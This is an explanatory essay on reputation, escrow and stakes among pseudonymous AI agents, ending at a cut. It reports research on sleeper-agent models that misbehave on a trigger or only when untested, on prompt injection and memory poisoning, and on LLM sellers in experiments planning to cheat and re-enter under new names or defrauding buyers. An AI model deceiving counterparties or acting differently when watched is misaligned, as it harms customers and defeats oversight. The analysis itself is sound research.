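# How AI agents can trust each other without persistent, verifiable identity

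## Background: dealing with a stranger who can change names

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Since 2025, such programs have been able to hire and pay one another. Suppose a small importer's agent needs 400 product descriptions translated from Thai by the evening and finds another agent that offers to do the job for $20. The offer consists of a web address, a payment address, and a few lines of praise that the seller wrote. The importer's agent has never dealt with this seller and has no contact with anyone who has. If it pays, it may get the translations, nonsense, or nothing at all.

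The usual way of paying makes this worse. Among the payment protocols built for agents, x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, has by far the most traffic, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). *Introducing x402* (Reppel, Dalal and Kim, 2025) describes how the buyer's agent asks a web server for something and the server replies with a price. The agent then signs a payment in a stablecoin (a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar) and repeats the request. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature and moves the money, and the server sends the goods. In the basic version, as *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) points out, there is no hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver, and the buyer cannot reverse the transfer. A refund is a separate payment, which the seller has to decide to make.

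The importer is the buying agent's principal, the person or organisation that runs an agent and gains from what it does. The selling agent also has a principal, but the importer does not know who it is. The importer's agent knows the seller only by a pseudonym, a name or cryptographic key not linked to a known person or firm. The seller could take the $20, abandon the pseudonym and generate a new key in a moment.

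### The trust game

The standard economic model of the importer's position is the trust game. In the laboratory version in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004), the buyer and seller each start with 35. The seller offers an item for 35 that is worth 50 to the buyer and costs the seller 20 to supply. The buyer first decides whether to send the money, and the seller then decides whether to ship.

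| What happens | Buyer ends with | Seller ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No purchase | 35 | 35 |
| Purchase, seller ships | 50 | 50 |
| Purchase, seller keeps the money and the item | 0 | 70 |

An honest sale takes the buyer and the seller from 35 each to 50 each. But once the buyer has paid, the seller can end up with 70 by not shipping. If the two will never meet again and nobody else will hear of it, a seller who cares only about money will not ship. A buyer who can work that out does not buy, and both stay at 35. Honest sellers lose sales too, because a buyer who cannot tell them from the others avoids them all.

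If the same buyer would come back every week, a seller who keeps the money gains 20 once but gives up a profit of 15 in every later week. Village shops work this way, but most online trade does not. Bolton and colleagues cite data from eBay, the auction site, in which 89% of encounters over five months were between a buyer and seller who met only once.

A shared record of sellers' past behavior can deter cheating the way repeat customers do. Bolton and colleagues explain this by imagining a buyer who always returns to the same seller but never remembers how the last purchase went. The seller can cheat this buyer indefinitely. But if a feedback system reminds the buyer before each purchase, cheating loses the seller future sales. In theory, the reminder works equally well whether it draws on the buyer's own experience or someone else's, because the seller only has to expect that some future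 buyer will know about the cheating.

The theory partly held up in the laboratory. A market with feedback traded much more efficiently than a market of strangers without it, but it gave people weaker reasons to trust and be trustworthy than a market in which the same pairs kept meeting. This was partly because a buyer who takes a chance on a seller produces information that mostly helps other buyers. The conditions were also favorable, because the experimenters supplied every seller's history and it was always accurate.

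The last round also poses a problem. The seller has no future sales to protect, so a purely selfish seller cheats, and a buyer who expects this refuses to trade. With no trade in the last round, a seller has nothing to protect in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round, leaving no trade at all. But if buyers believe that even a few sellers would ship out of conscience, selfish sellers do well to imitate them, at least until the last few rounds. A good record is therefore decent evidence about a seller who means to stay in business, but much weaker evidence about one who is about to leave.

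Both remedies need the seller to keep the same name, so that the weekly customer can recognise them and their record can stay attached to them. If a seller can cheat on Monday and reopen under another name on Tuesday, Tuesday's buyer sees an empty record and doesn't learn about the cheating.

The person behind the name, however, does not have to stay the same. The economist David Kreps showed this in a 1990 model, which the study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2016) explain. Each seller is in business for a single period, but can buy an established name at the start and sell it at the end. Buyers deal only with names that have no abuse on record, so an abused name is worth nothing to the next owner. A seller who paid enough for the name therefore behaves well, even without future trade of their own. This works only while buyers expect it to. A market in which nobody trusts anyone is also stable, and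 the notes call the good outcome the more fragile of the two.

Kreps's seller behaves well because the name is valuable. Here, a persistent identity means one that its holder cannot drop and replace without losing something of value. It need not reveal who the holder is.

### What a name proves, and how cheats get round it

"Verified identity" can mean several things. The easiest to supply is proof that a party controls a key, which a digital signature provides very reliably. The importer's agent can be sure that the offer, the payment address and tomorrow's message all come from the holder of the same key, but it learns nothing else about that holder.

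Identifying the person or company behind the key requires a third party, such as a bank, a company register or a certificate authority, that has checked their identity and is willing to vouch for it. Anyone harmed then knows whom to complain about or sue.

The importer can't tell from either of these whether the translations will arrive. A registered company can deliver bad work, and an anonymous key can have a record of ten thousand good deliveries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the certificates that secure ordinary websites, which authenticate a domain but not its owner's conduct. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for public registries of agents, similarly warns that the registry can prove that a description belongs to a given agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless.

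Past conduct is the natural evidence for future conduct, but it is less reliable when new names are easy to get. A seller with a bad record can return under a new name, which is called whitewashing. A new seller can also fake a good record by running fifty other names that pose as satisfied customers. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many identities that pose as independent parties.

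Buyers can also protect themselves with escrow or stakes. In escrow, a third party or a program holds the $20 until the buyer accepts the delivery or somebody decides the dispute. A stake is a deposit that the seller loses if misconduct is established. In both cases, the buyer has to trust whoever holds the escrow or judges the misconduct, and that party may be a stranger too. The classic way to exploit accumulated trust is the exit scam, in which someone builds up trust, then disappears with everything entrusted to them at that moment. Both individual sellers and market operators do this. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest drug markets on the internet, vanished with about $12 million of bitcoin that they were holding in escrow.

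### Markets where people trade under pseudonyms

Much of the evidence on this comes from people. On eBay, sellers trade under user names and buyers post public ratings after each sale. Field studies that Bolton and colleagues survey found that sellers with good ratings were more likely to sell and could expect higher prices. But the ratings did not make online trade safe. The same paper cites a 2002 industry estimate that fraud was 12 times as common in internet transactions as in shops. eBay is also a mild case, because a cheated buyer can try to get help from a payment company, the police or a court.

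A buyer on a darknet market has none of these. Darknet markets are shopping sites that mostly sell illegal drugs. People reach them through software such as Tor, which hides where a connection comes from. Silk Road, which opened in February 2011, was the first to combine Tor with escrow in bitcoin. One estimate from 2013 put its sales at about $300,000 a day. American authorities shut it down that October, and its successors copied the design.

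A buyer typically registers a user name and browses listings that look much like eBay's, with each vendor's ratings alongside. To order, the buyer sends cryptocurrency to an escrow account that the market runs. The vendor posts the parcel and usually gets paid after it arrives. The buyer then leaves feedback. Some buyers agree to "finalize early", which releases the money before the parcel arrives. This speeds up the transaction but gives up the protection of escrow. Before vendors can list anything, a market may require a referral, proof of a good record on another market, or a cash deposit.

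That one purchase involves escrow, feedback, an entry cost and sometimes a stake, between people who don't know each other's names and could hardly take a dispute to court. The trade has survived police raids and repeated exit scams. When Europol took down Archetyp Market in June 2025, the site had an estimated 3,200 vendors and 600,000 customers. The numbers are rough, since researchers have to infer sales from listings and feedback copied from the sites, but there is little doubt that people can sustain a large trade this way. It is less certain how well these methods would work for agents, since a principal can copy or replace an agent in ways that aren't possible with a human seller.

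### Markets where agents trade

The agent markets are much younger. They run on a handful of protocols, and each covers a different part of a deal.

A2A, short for Agent2Agent, is a standard for communication between agents. An agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send the agent tasks. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and by August 2026 more than 150 organisations backed it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Since March 2026 the standard has supported signed cards, which let other agents check the key but not the agent's conduct. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) observed in *ERC-8004* that A2A assumed the two agents already trusted each other, and proposed their own standard for agents that don't.

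ERC-8004 went live in January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that no single operator controls) that can also run programs. It defines three public registries. The first gives each agent a token as its identity, which the owner can transfer to someone else. The second stores feedback from clients, and the third records independent checks of an agent's work. ERC-8004 does not cover payment, which x402 handles.

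*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow on jobs that take longer than a web request. The client locks the payment in a program on the blockchain, and the provider submits the work. Once the work is submitted, only an evaluator named at the start can release the payment or reject the work. If the deadline passes without a decision, the client gets a refund. The importer's $20 would be much safer this way, provided the evaluator is reliable.

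*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a Coinbase figure of more than 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026, and a count of more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October. Both numbers should be treated as large overestimates of the scale of agent activity.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base, one of the two blockchains that carry most of the traffic. They found 136.7 million payments in the 280 days to 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. In 21% of them, the payer paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a cluster of linked accounts. Some of these may be innocent, such as a wallet company's internal bookkeeping, but they are not trade between strangers. At most $20.3 million could be independent demand,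 and only about $188,000 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name. Faking the volume is easy because facilitators pay the network fees, which came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments.

The number of registered identities also overstates real use. In May 2026, Xiong and colleagues found more than 170,000 agents in the ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains. Depending on the blockchain, between 3% and 15% of them had a valid registration file and at least one working service. So the open agent economy exists and its tools are in use, but there is still little trade between strangers, and the designs will face a harder test when there is more money to steal.

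### Why not just verify everyone?

Verifying the other side makes sense for a $200,000 contract, and these protocols don't prevent it. For a 32-cent purchase, checking the seller's legal identity could easily cost more than the purchase itself. The check could also take longer than the agent's lifetime if its principal started it for a single job and will shut it down in ten minutes.

Privacy is another reason. Anyone can read payments on a public blockchain, which made Ling and colleagues' study possible. If an importer's agent paid under the firm's own name, competitors could see the firm's suppliers and spending.

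Someone would also have to issue the identities. An issuer can refuse applicants, charge them, or exclude whole countries, and if it fails, everyone who relies on it is affected. CryptoSlate reported that Ethereum's official account promoted ERC-8004 as a way for AI services to "interoperate without gatekeepers". Open entry also lets a new developer with a good translation agent start selling the same day without asking for permission.

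Cheats also benefit from all of these features, especially the ability to change names without penalty. Honest users don't need that ability for their own reasons for staying unverified. An importer that wants to hide its suppliers from competitors, or a developer who wants to start selling today, could accept a penalty for abandoning a name, as long as nobody had to learn whose it was.

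## What an AI agent's name vouches for

Suppose the importer's agent finds a translation agent that has used the same key for a year and has 3,000 good reviews. Those reviews may not show how the next job will go, because everything about the agent except its key may have changed during the year. Past reviews would be a reasonable guide to a human translator's next job, since the same person will do the work.

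### What can change behind one key

The operator of a language-model agent can replace any of its parts without changing the key. The model produces the text, and the operator may switch to a cheaper one, or its supplier may update it without telling anyone. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every job, is even easier to change. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites work in which a different persona in the prompt made a model's output up to six times as toxic.

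The operator can also add or remove tools, such as a glossary or a search engine, and can edit or wipe the agent's memory, which is a store of text outside the model. Outsiders can sometimes reach the memory too. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories, with 98.2% success. One name may also cover several agents, with a coordinating program that assigns jobs to different models, and the customer can't tell which one did the work.

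A human translator with 3,000 good reviews can take on only so much work, but an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent at once under the same key. Copying lets a good seller serve more customers, but it also lets a bad one collect a thousand payments before the first complaint appears.

An agent's operator can also change, because the owner of an ERC-8004 token can sell it along with its reviews. In Kreps's model, being able to sell a name keeps its owner honest, but only if the name is worth more than the owner could steal with it. Suppose a name with 3,000 reviews sells for $2,000. If customers would entrust it with only $300 before complaints appeared, a buyer who cheated would destroy a $2,000 asset to gain $300. But if copies of the agent could accept a thousand $20 jobs in an afternoon, the buyer could collect $20,000, so buying well-reviewed names to cheat customers would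 be profitable.

The blockchain records each transfer of a token, so a careful customer could ignore reviews from before the last sale. But an owner can hand over the private key, or sell a company that holds it, and the registry will show no change. If sales were banned, an owner who planned to quit would have no reason to protect the name's reputation, like the seller in the last round of the trust game.

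### Protocol identity and economic identity

ERC-8004 gives an agent a lasting identifier and a record of the blockchain address that controls it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) calls this a protocol identity and contrasts it with an economic identity, which ERC-8004 does not supply. The holder of an economic identity faces consequences for misconduct, such as exclusion from the market, legal liability or the cost of starting again.

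A good record can partly fill this gap. Gatta and colleagues treat reputation as a form of capital, because it brings future business to whoever controls the name. The translation agent's owner could have thrown the token away on the day of registration and lost almost nothing, but after 3,000 good reviews it is worth money. How much the owner would lose by abandoning it now depends on how quickly a new name could win the same customers.

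A cheat does not always need a new name, though. The model in *Tempting the Agent* separates the score from the depth of the record behind it. Suppose a market gives the latest period a weight of 5% in the score. If a seller with a score of 0.98 cheats everyone for one period and is rated zero for it, the score drops only to 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93, and the seller keeps the long record. Changing names would lose the seller both. When scores change slowly, a cheat may therefore do better by keeping the same name. For this reason, Gatta and colleagues see value in rules that attach misconduct to the name and stop its holder from benefiting from the old record.

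### The argument that agents cannot have a reputation

In a paper for FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, Hu and colleagues argue that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents. They think the problem is more fundamental than how easily an agent can get a new name.

They begin with eight conditions that reputation needs to work among people. A person must keep the same identity, behave consistently and deal with others repeatedly. That person and the community must both remember what happened. Other people must be able to observe the person's conduct and learn from what happens to cheats. A bad reputation must hurt the person who has it, and a new identity must be hard to get. People meet these conditions fairly well because each has one body, which lasts, can suffer and cannot be copied.

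Agents have no such body. Their parts are replaceable, their character depends on the prompt, their memory can be detached, and anyone with the files can copy them. Hu and colleagues call them "dissociative", by analogy with dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory. Courts have never settled who is responsible for what in such cases. Hu and colleagues consider agents a harder case because their versions do not even share a body. They also argue that agents lack four properties that reputation is supposed to sustain: identifiability, predictability, credibility and rehabilitability.

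Identifiability fails because a key or web address identifies a container without verifying what runs inside it. An operator can earn reviews with an expensive model and then swap in a cheap one, which the paper calls config-swap laundering. Clean-slate laundering is the whitewashing described earlier. In fork laundering, someone clones a trusted agent, for instance by training an imitation on its answers, and runs a modified version under another name. This seems less worrying in a market with public records, because the clone starts with an empty record.

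A name doesn't make an agent predictable, because the behavior behind it keeps changing. Models drift out of their assigned character during ordinary conversations, and suppliers update them without notice. An agent may also behave well only when it is being tested. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents" that behave badly when they encounter a trigger, and later safety training did not remove this behavior. Hu and colleagues conclude that an agent's score is systematically misleading, not just noisy like a person's. That seems too strong for the translation agent, whose reviews come from paying customers and so reflect the behavior that the next customer cares about. The reviews would mislead mainly if the agent treated that customer differently, most plausibly because the job was much larger.

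Credibility fails when good scores no longer reflect good conduct, which can easily happen when the size of the job changes. Hu and colleagues use the term "speed washing" for an agent doing many small jobs honestly within hours and then cheating on a big one. At the average x402 payment of 32 cents, 3,000 honest sales amount to $960 of trade, which is poor evidence of how an agent will handle a $20,000 job. Hu and colleagues add that a misleading score also does harm by leading users to delegate more important work and by shifting blame from operators, whom a government could regulate, to a score for which nobody is accountable.

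Rehabilitability fails because punishing an agent achieves nothing. Hu and colleagues consider four standard justifications for punishment, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Deterrence needs a lasting expectation of consequences, but a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) stay fixed while it works, so a warning disappears when the session ends. Retribution needs someone who can suffer. Removing an offender does no good if an identical copy can start within seconds. Reform needs an offender who learns from experience, whereas retraining is something engineers do to a model.

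The paper's alternative is to monitor agents while they work and automatically restrict or stop them when they misbehave. It would also cryptographically bind each identity to a particular configuration and reset the agent's reputation whenever that configuration changed. The reset fits poorly with the rest of the argument, because it makes sense only if an unchanged agent's reputation is worth something. It would also erase an honest seller's reviews at every upgrade.

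### Punishing the owner instead

One reply is that the agent does not need to feel the effects of a bad reputation, because its principal will. If the translation agent's reviews get much worse, the principal loses income and has good reason to fix the prompt or go back to the better model. Because the principal can replace the language model in an afternoon, it matters little that nobody can shame the model into improving.

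Hu and colleagues expect this reply and think it works only for now. Today's agent services have identifiable operators. But as agents hire agents that hire further agents, the human at the top may take the blame for events they barely understood or controlled. Eventually some agents will have no principal at all, because another agent launched them or because their owner abandoned them while they were still running. Hu and colleagues expect the web to move in this direction.

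This answer is more convincing about legal blame than about lost income. A court has to find the operator, but customers can reduce an anonymous operator's income by leaving. The principal at the top of a long chain may not know why a subcontractor failed, but can still hire a different one. By the paper's own account, company reputations work because shareholders, executives and employees bear the losses. An agent's reputation works for the same reason when its owner lives off its earnings.

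Bad reviews of an abandoned agent can still warn customers, but nobody is left to respond to them. An agent that pays for its own computing may also have nobody who cares about its reviews, but it will run out of money and stop if its customers leave.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a few conditions hold. Reputation can discipline an agent's owner only if the owner collects the agent's future earnings and controls how it works. Bad deliveries must also show up in the record, and the owner must lose more by dropping the name than it gains by cheating. Reputation would be inapplicable to agents in general only if at least one of these conditions failed almost everywhere.

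Hu and colleagues' strongest argument is that a new name costs almost nothing, since a new key is almost free. But people who trade under pseudonyms have the same problem, and Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could in principle make fake identities unprofitable. A problem more particular to language models is that an agent can change without its owner knowing. The supplier may update the model, or an outsider may hide instructions in text that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent may therefore produce nonsense even when its owner has a lot to lose, so a good record is better evidence of the owner's incentives than of the quality of the next job. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose to reduce this problem by binding together the responsible user, the agent's code and its blockchain identity.

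Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) are much more optimistic about reputation. Their Google DeepMind paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, makes trust and reputation the foundation for large-scale delegation among agents. They define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as a private threshold that each client sets according to the job. An agent with low trust would face mandatory oversight and limits on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation would work with little intervention. Since a damaged reputation reduces future earnings, they expect agents to have a strong incentive to behave reliably. But that incentive depends on the history staying attached to whoever receives the earnings, so an owner who can profitably start again with a new key escapes it.

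Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by taking only easy jobs, and they suggest signed credentials for specific skills, such as translating legal documents. They also want clients to check an agent's current state and monitor its work. Both papers favor monitoring, and their practical disagreement is over whether an agent with a good record should get less of it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that it should, because checking takes a lot of resources, while *Dissociative Identity* disagrees because the agent that earned the record may no longer be there.

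### Experiments with language models

Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence on whether language models respond to reputation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a donor game. In each round, one agent could give up something to provide another agent with a larger benefit. The same two agents never met again, so the recipient could not return the favor. In one version, only those two knew what the donor had done. In another, the recipient posted a message about the donor that every agent could read. Each agent made four decisions as a donor and was not told when the game would end.

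The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models never gave anything without the messages, but gave between 69% and 100% of the time with them. The other four gave between 0% and 36% of the time without the messages and between 60% and 99% with them. If the agents knew when the game would end, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with the messages, as the standard theory predicts.

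These results count against the claim that fixed weights rule out deterrence. The models' weights did not change during the game. It was enough that each agent was instructed to maximise its own long-term payoff and could read what others had written. The messages also gave some protection against a bad newcomer. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never gave, the others gave it less and less as its record grew, but this depended on the newcomer keeping its name.

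Reputation did less well in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *CoopEval* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates, including the prisoner's dilemma and a version of the trust game. In the repeated versions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so games lasted five rounds on average. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

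| Conditions | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One round, no help | 7% |
| New partner each round, with that partner's recent actions visible | 32% |
| As above, with the actions of the partner's earlier partners also visible | 23% |
| Same partner every round | 59% |
| A mediator that can choose on the players' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

In *CoopEval*, knowing a stranger's record helped, but much less than meeting the same partner again. Bolton and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with people. Extra information about the partner's earlier partners did not help, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly. The gap between these results and those of the donor game suggests that the form of the information also matters, since agents in the donor game read written judgments of each other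 rather than the lists of past actions used in *CoopEval*.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less clear test, a market experiment in which ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds, all run by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers repeated this five times. A seller made $4 on an honest high-quality item and $6 on a low-quality item sold as high-quality. With ratings alone, an average of 46 out of 357 sales (about 13%) were counterfeit. When sellers could also back their claims with a deposit that a cheated buyer could win, the average fell to 14 out of 462 (about 3%).

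However, the buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever the ratings. Bad ratings therefore didn't reduce a seller's sales, and a purely selfish seller would have cheated every time. The sellers' relative honesty is evidence about GPT-4o, but the experiment can't show how well ratings work when they affect sales.

Buyers can also fail to use the information they have, and a seller's record won't deter fraud if buyers ignore it. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied markets for expert services, where sellers know better than buyers what the buyers need. Over repeated rounds, sellers run by GPT-5.1 got away with widespread fraud because the buyers seemed to look mostly at prices.

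None of these experiments compared the same market with and without the option for agents to reset their names. Lei and colleagues came closest. They questioned sellers before the sellers acted and found that they intended to return under a new identity in 63% of cases and to cheat near the end in all cases. They also report that some sellers did re-enter, but they did not measure how much the option to re-enter harmed the market.

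In the reputation games in *CoopEval*, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. This suggests that a cheat who could wipe its record would do well against them. But nobody has a history in the first round, so the partners without one were not newcomers to an established market. A model might be more suspicious of a blank record if everyone else had a long one.

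## Working out when cheating and vanishing pays

An owner gains from abandoning a name only if cheating brings in more than the name would have earned. Klein and Leffler (1981) make this comparison for ordinary firms in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. In their model, no court enforces promises and buyers can't judge quality before they pay. But buyers know which firm they are dealing with and tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. A firm that cares only about money stays honest if its future profits, converted into today's money, are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

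Honest firms therefore need to make a profit. Ordinary competition pushes prices down until they just cover costs, which leaves a firm with nothing to lose when its customers leave. Buyers who want good quality have to keep paying more than it costs to produce, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money". A rival can't take the business by charging less, because buyers who understand the situation see that the cheaper firm has too little to lose by cheating. AI buyers may not see this. The buyers in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* looked mostly at prices, so they might well have chosen the cheaper firm.

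Shapiro's working paper *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980; published in revised form in 1983) gives a formula for how far above cost a price must be to keep a seller honest. Suppose a good translation costs the seller $10 to produce, a worthless one costs $2, and interest between one sale and the next is 10%. The lowest price that keeps the seller honest is the $10 cost plus 10% of the $8 that cheating would save, or $10.80. At that price, the seller can make $8.80 once by delivering a worthless translation, or 80 cents on every sale by delivering good ones. Counting the current sale, those 80-cent profits are also worth $8.80 today.

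The extra has to be larger if buyers are slow to notice bad work. It roughly quadruples at low interest rates if they take four periods to notice instead of one, and it doubles if they notice only half of the bad deliveries.

In Shapiro's model, newcomers must sell their first good translation for $2, at a loss of $8. If they could charge more, someone could open a business, sell one worthless translation at a profit and close. Newcomers recover the $8 through the 80-cent profit on each later sale. The loss works as a re-entry cost because a cheat who returned under a new name would have to take it again.

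Klein and Leffler assume, in a footnote, that a cheat cannot reopen in the same industry under another name. They also point out that firms have a lot to lose when they have spent money on things they can't resell, such as a sign or brand advertising. Much less of an agent's value depends on its name, because its owner can move the model, prompt and code to a new key and lose only the reputation.

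Cheating may also pay because agents can be copied. In Klein and Leffler's model, a high enough price keeps a firm honest only if the firm can't expand too much when it cheats. At 5% interest per period, the limit is an increase of 20 times its normal output. They considered larger increases unrealistic for most products, but an agent's owner can start a thousand copies. Faster detection would raise this limit, since less interest builds up between purchases. The copies would also still need to find customers.

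When names are replaceable, the owner also counts what the next name will earn. A purely selfish owner stays honest if:

gain from cheating once + future profit under a new name ≤ future profit under the old name + re-entry cost + lost stake

### A model of agents with replaceable names

Gatta and colleagues turn this comparison into a model of an agent that handles other people's money. Such an agent might book freight for small importers. Customers send it money, and it pays the shipping companies and keeps a commission.

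Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the agent's name. The reputation level is the name's average rating, and the maturity is the amount of recent evidence behind that rating. Together they determine the volume, the money customers entrust to the agent in one period. In the paper's numerical examples, volume is the square root of the product of level and maturity. If an agent with the best possible name handles $1,000 a month, an agent with perfect ratings but a quarter of the maturity handles $500. A new name starts at 0.01 on both measures, so its agent handles $10.

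Each period, the owner chooses between honest work and cheating. An honest agent earns its fee, less the costs of doing good work and keeping money locked up as a stake. A cheating agent takes a fixed share of the volume, forfeits its stake and pays the re-entry cost to return next period under a new name.

| Quantity | Value in the example below |
|---|---|
| Volume | up to $1,000 a month; $10 for a new name |
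| Fee | 6% of volume |
| Extractable share (what a cheat can take) | 70% of volume |
| Discount factor | 0.9 |
| Re-entry cost | $50 |
| Stake | none at first |
| Cost of capital locked up as a stake | 3% a month |

These values come from the paper's numerical analysis, scaled so that the best name handles $1,000. A period can be any length, and this example uses a month. A discount factor of 0.9 means the owner values a dollar next month at 90 cents today and a dollar the month after at 81 cents. A steady income of $1 a month, starting now, is therefore worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = $10. An owner might discount the future this heavily if it expects a better agent to take its customers soon.

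### Why a better reputation can make cheating more attractive

A better reputation brings an agent more business, which its owner would lose by cheating, but it also puts more money in the agent's hands for the owner to steal. Gatta and colleagues' main finding is that the amount the owner could steal can grow by more than the amount the owner would lose.

With the values above, an extra dollar of monthly volume earns an honest agent 6 cents a month, which is worth 60 cents today. The same dollar adds 70 cents to what the agent can steal, so it adds 10 cents to the temptation, which the paper defines as the value of cheating minus the value of staying honest.

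When reputations change very slowly and there is no stake, temptation grows with reputation if

extractable share × (1 − discount factor) > fee.

Here the left side is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, just above the fee of 0.06. If the fee were 8%, an extra dollar of volume would be worth 80 cents to an honest agent, and a better reputation would make cheating less attractive.

The condition is easiest to meet when an agent handles a lot of money for a small commission. A translation agent that makes $12 on a $20 job, by contrast, has a profit margin of 60%. Even if it could keep the whole $20 without doing any work, the left side would be 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, far below 0.6. Reputation should therefore work much better for agents that sell their own work at a good profit than for agents that pass on other people's money.

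Growing temptation does not by itself make cheating profitable, because the theft must also cover the cost of starting again.

### A worked example

The calculation is simplest if reputation changes slowly enough to treat as fixed. An honest agent then keeps its present volume forever, and a new name stays at $10 a month. The model's owner spends nothing on good work because it can't improve the rating.

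An honest agent with the best name earns $60 a month, which is worth $600 today. If it cheats, it takes $700 and pays $50 to start again under a new name. That name earns 60 cents a month from next month, which is worth $5.40 today. Cheating is therefore worth $655.40 in total, or $55.40 more than staying honest.

| Monthly volume | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating now |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $120.00 | $95.40 |
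| $446 | $267.60 | $267.60 |
| $1,000 | $600.00 | $655.40 |

Cheating pays above $446 a month. So a customer who picked the agent with the best record would be choosing one with a reason to steal, while an agent with a middling record would have no such reason. Letting reputable agents handle larger sums with less oversight, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes, would be risky for a market unless something else increased what those agents would lose by cheating.

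The result depends heavily on the re-entry cost. At $5, cheating pays at every volume from $10 up. The owner of a brand-new name can steal $7, pay $5 for the next name and keep $2, rather than earn 60 cents honestly, and can repeat this every month. Above $6.40, cheating with a brand-new name no longer pays, but cheating with the best names still can. The re-entry cost has to reach about $105 before cheating stops paying at every volume up to $1,000.

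The $105 figure is probably too low for a real market, because it assumes that business under a new name never grows. At the other extreme, suppose a new name immediately attracted the full $1,000 a month. An agent that cheated every month would take $700 each time instead of earning $60, so the re-entry cost would have to be at least $640 to stop it. Between these extremes, the cost needed depends largely on how quickly customers trust a newcomer.

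Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer, including the cost of good work. When each period had a weight of 0.1% in the reputation, the boundary between honesty and cheating almost matched the simple formula. At weights of 10% and 20%, the two differed clearly, and temptation no longer always rose with reputation. The example therefore applies to markets where a record takes a long time to build, and may not apply to an agent that can complete thousands of small jobs in a day.

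Other things being equal, cheating is more attractive when a cheat can keep its old name and part of its reputation. In the computed examples, forcing cheats to start from nothing generally narrowed the range of reputations at which agents gained by cheating. A high re-entry cost is therefore of little use if the market's ratings react so slowly that cheats don't need to re-enter.

### Adding a stake

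Suppose the market requires a deposit of 8% of volume, which a cheat always loses. The best agent has $80 locked up, which costs it $2.40 a month. Its honest income falls from $60 to $57.60 a month, worth $576 today. If it cheats, it takes $700, loses the $80, pays the $50 re-entry cost and gets a new name worth about $5.18. That comes to $575.18, so staying honest is worth 82 cents more. The break-even deposit is about 7.9% of volume.

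A stake can also make up for a low re-entry cost. With a re-entry cost of only $5, a stake of about 15% of volume would make honesty pay at every volume from $10 up. This suits a market that wants to let newcomers in cheaply, since a new agent with $10 of business would deposit only $1.50.

These stakes are small because an owner who cheats also loses an established name. If a new name could attract the same volume immediately, the required stake would rise to about 61% of volume, even with a $50 re-entry cost. Market operators who don't know how quickly cheats can rebuild their volume therefore can't be confident that an 8% stake is enough.

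Gatta and colleagues find that a higher stake never increases the effort honest agents put into good work and may reduce it. Good work brings in more volume later, but more volume requires locking up more capital, which reduces the reward for good work. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

A stake can even make cheating more tempting if capital is expensive. In one of the paper's examples, the discount factor is 0.95 and locked-up capital costs 7.5% a period. An extra dollar of stake takes $1 from a cheat, but holding it costs an honest agent $1.50 over time. So when the volume is large enough, raising the stake makes cheating relatively more attractive, though it may still be worse than staying honest. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the limit of fixed reputations, raising the stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the cost of capital stays below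 the fee. They did not study what happens when it exceeds the fee. A cost above the fee would be a serious problem for agents with very thin margins, who most need a stake. Paying interest on the deposit would help.

### When a cheat may not be caught

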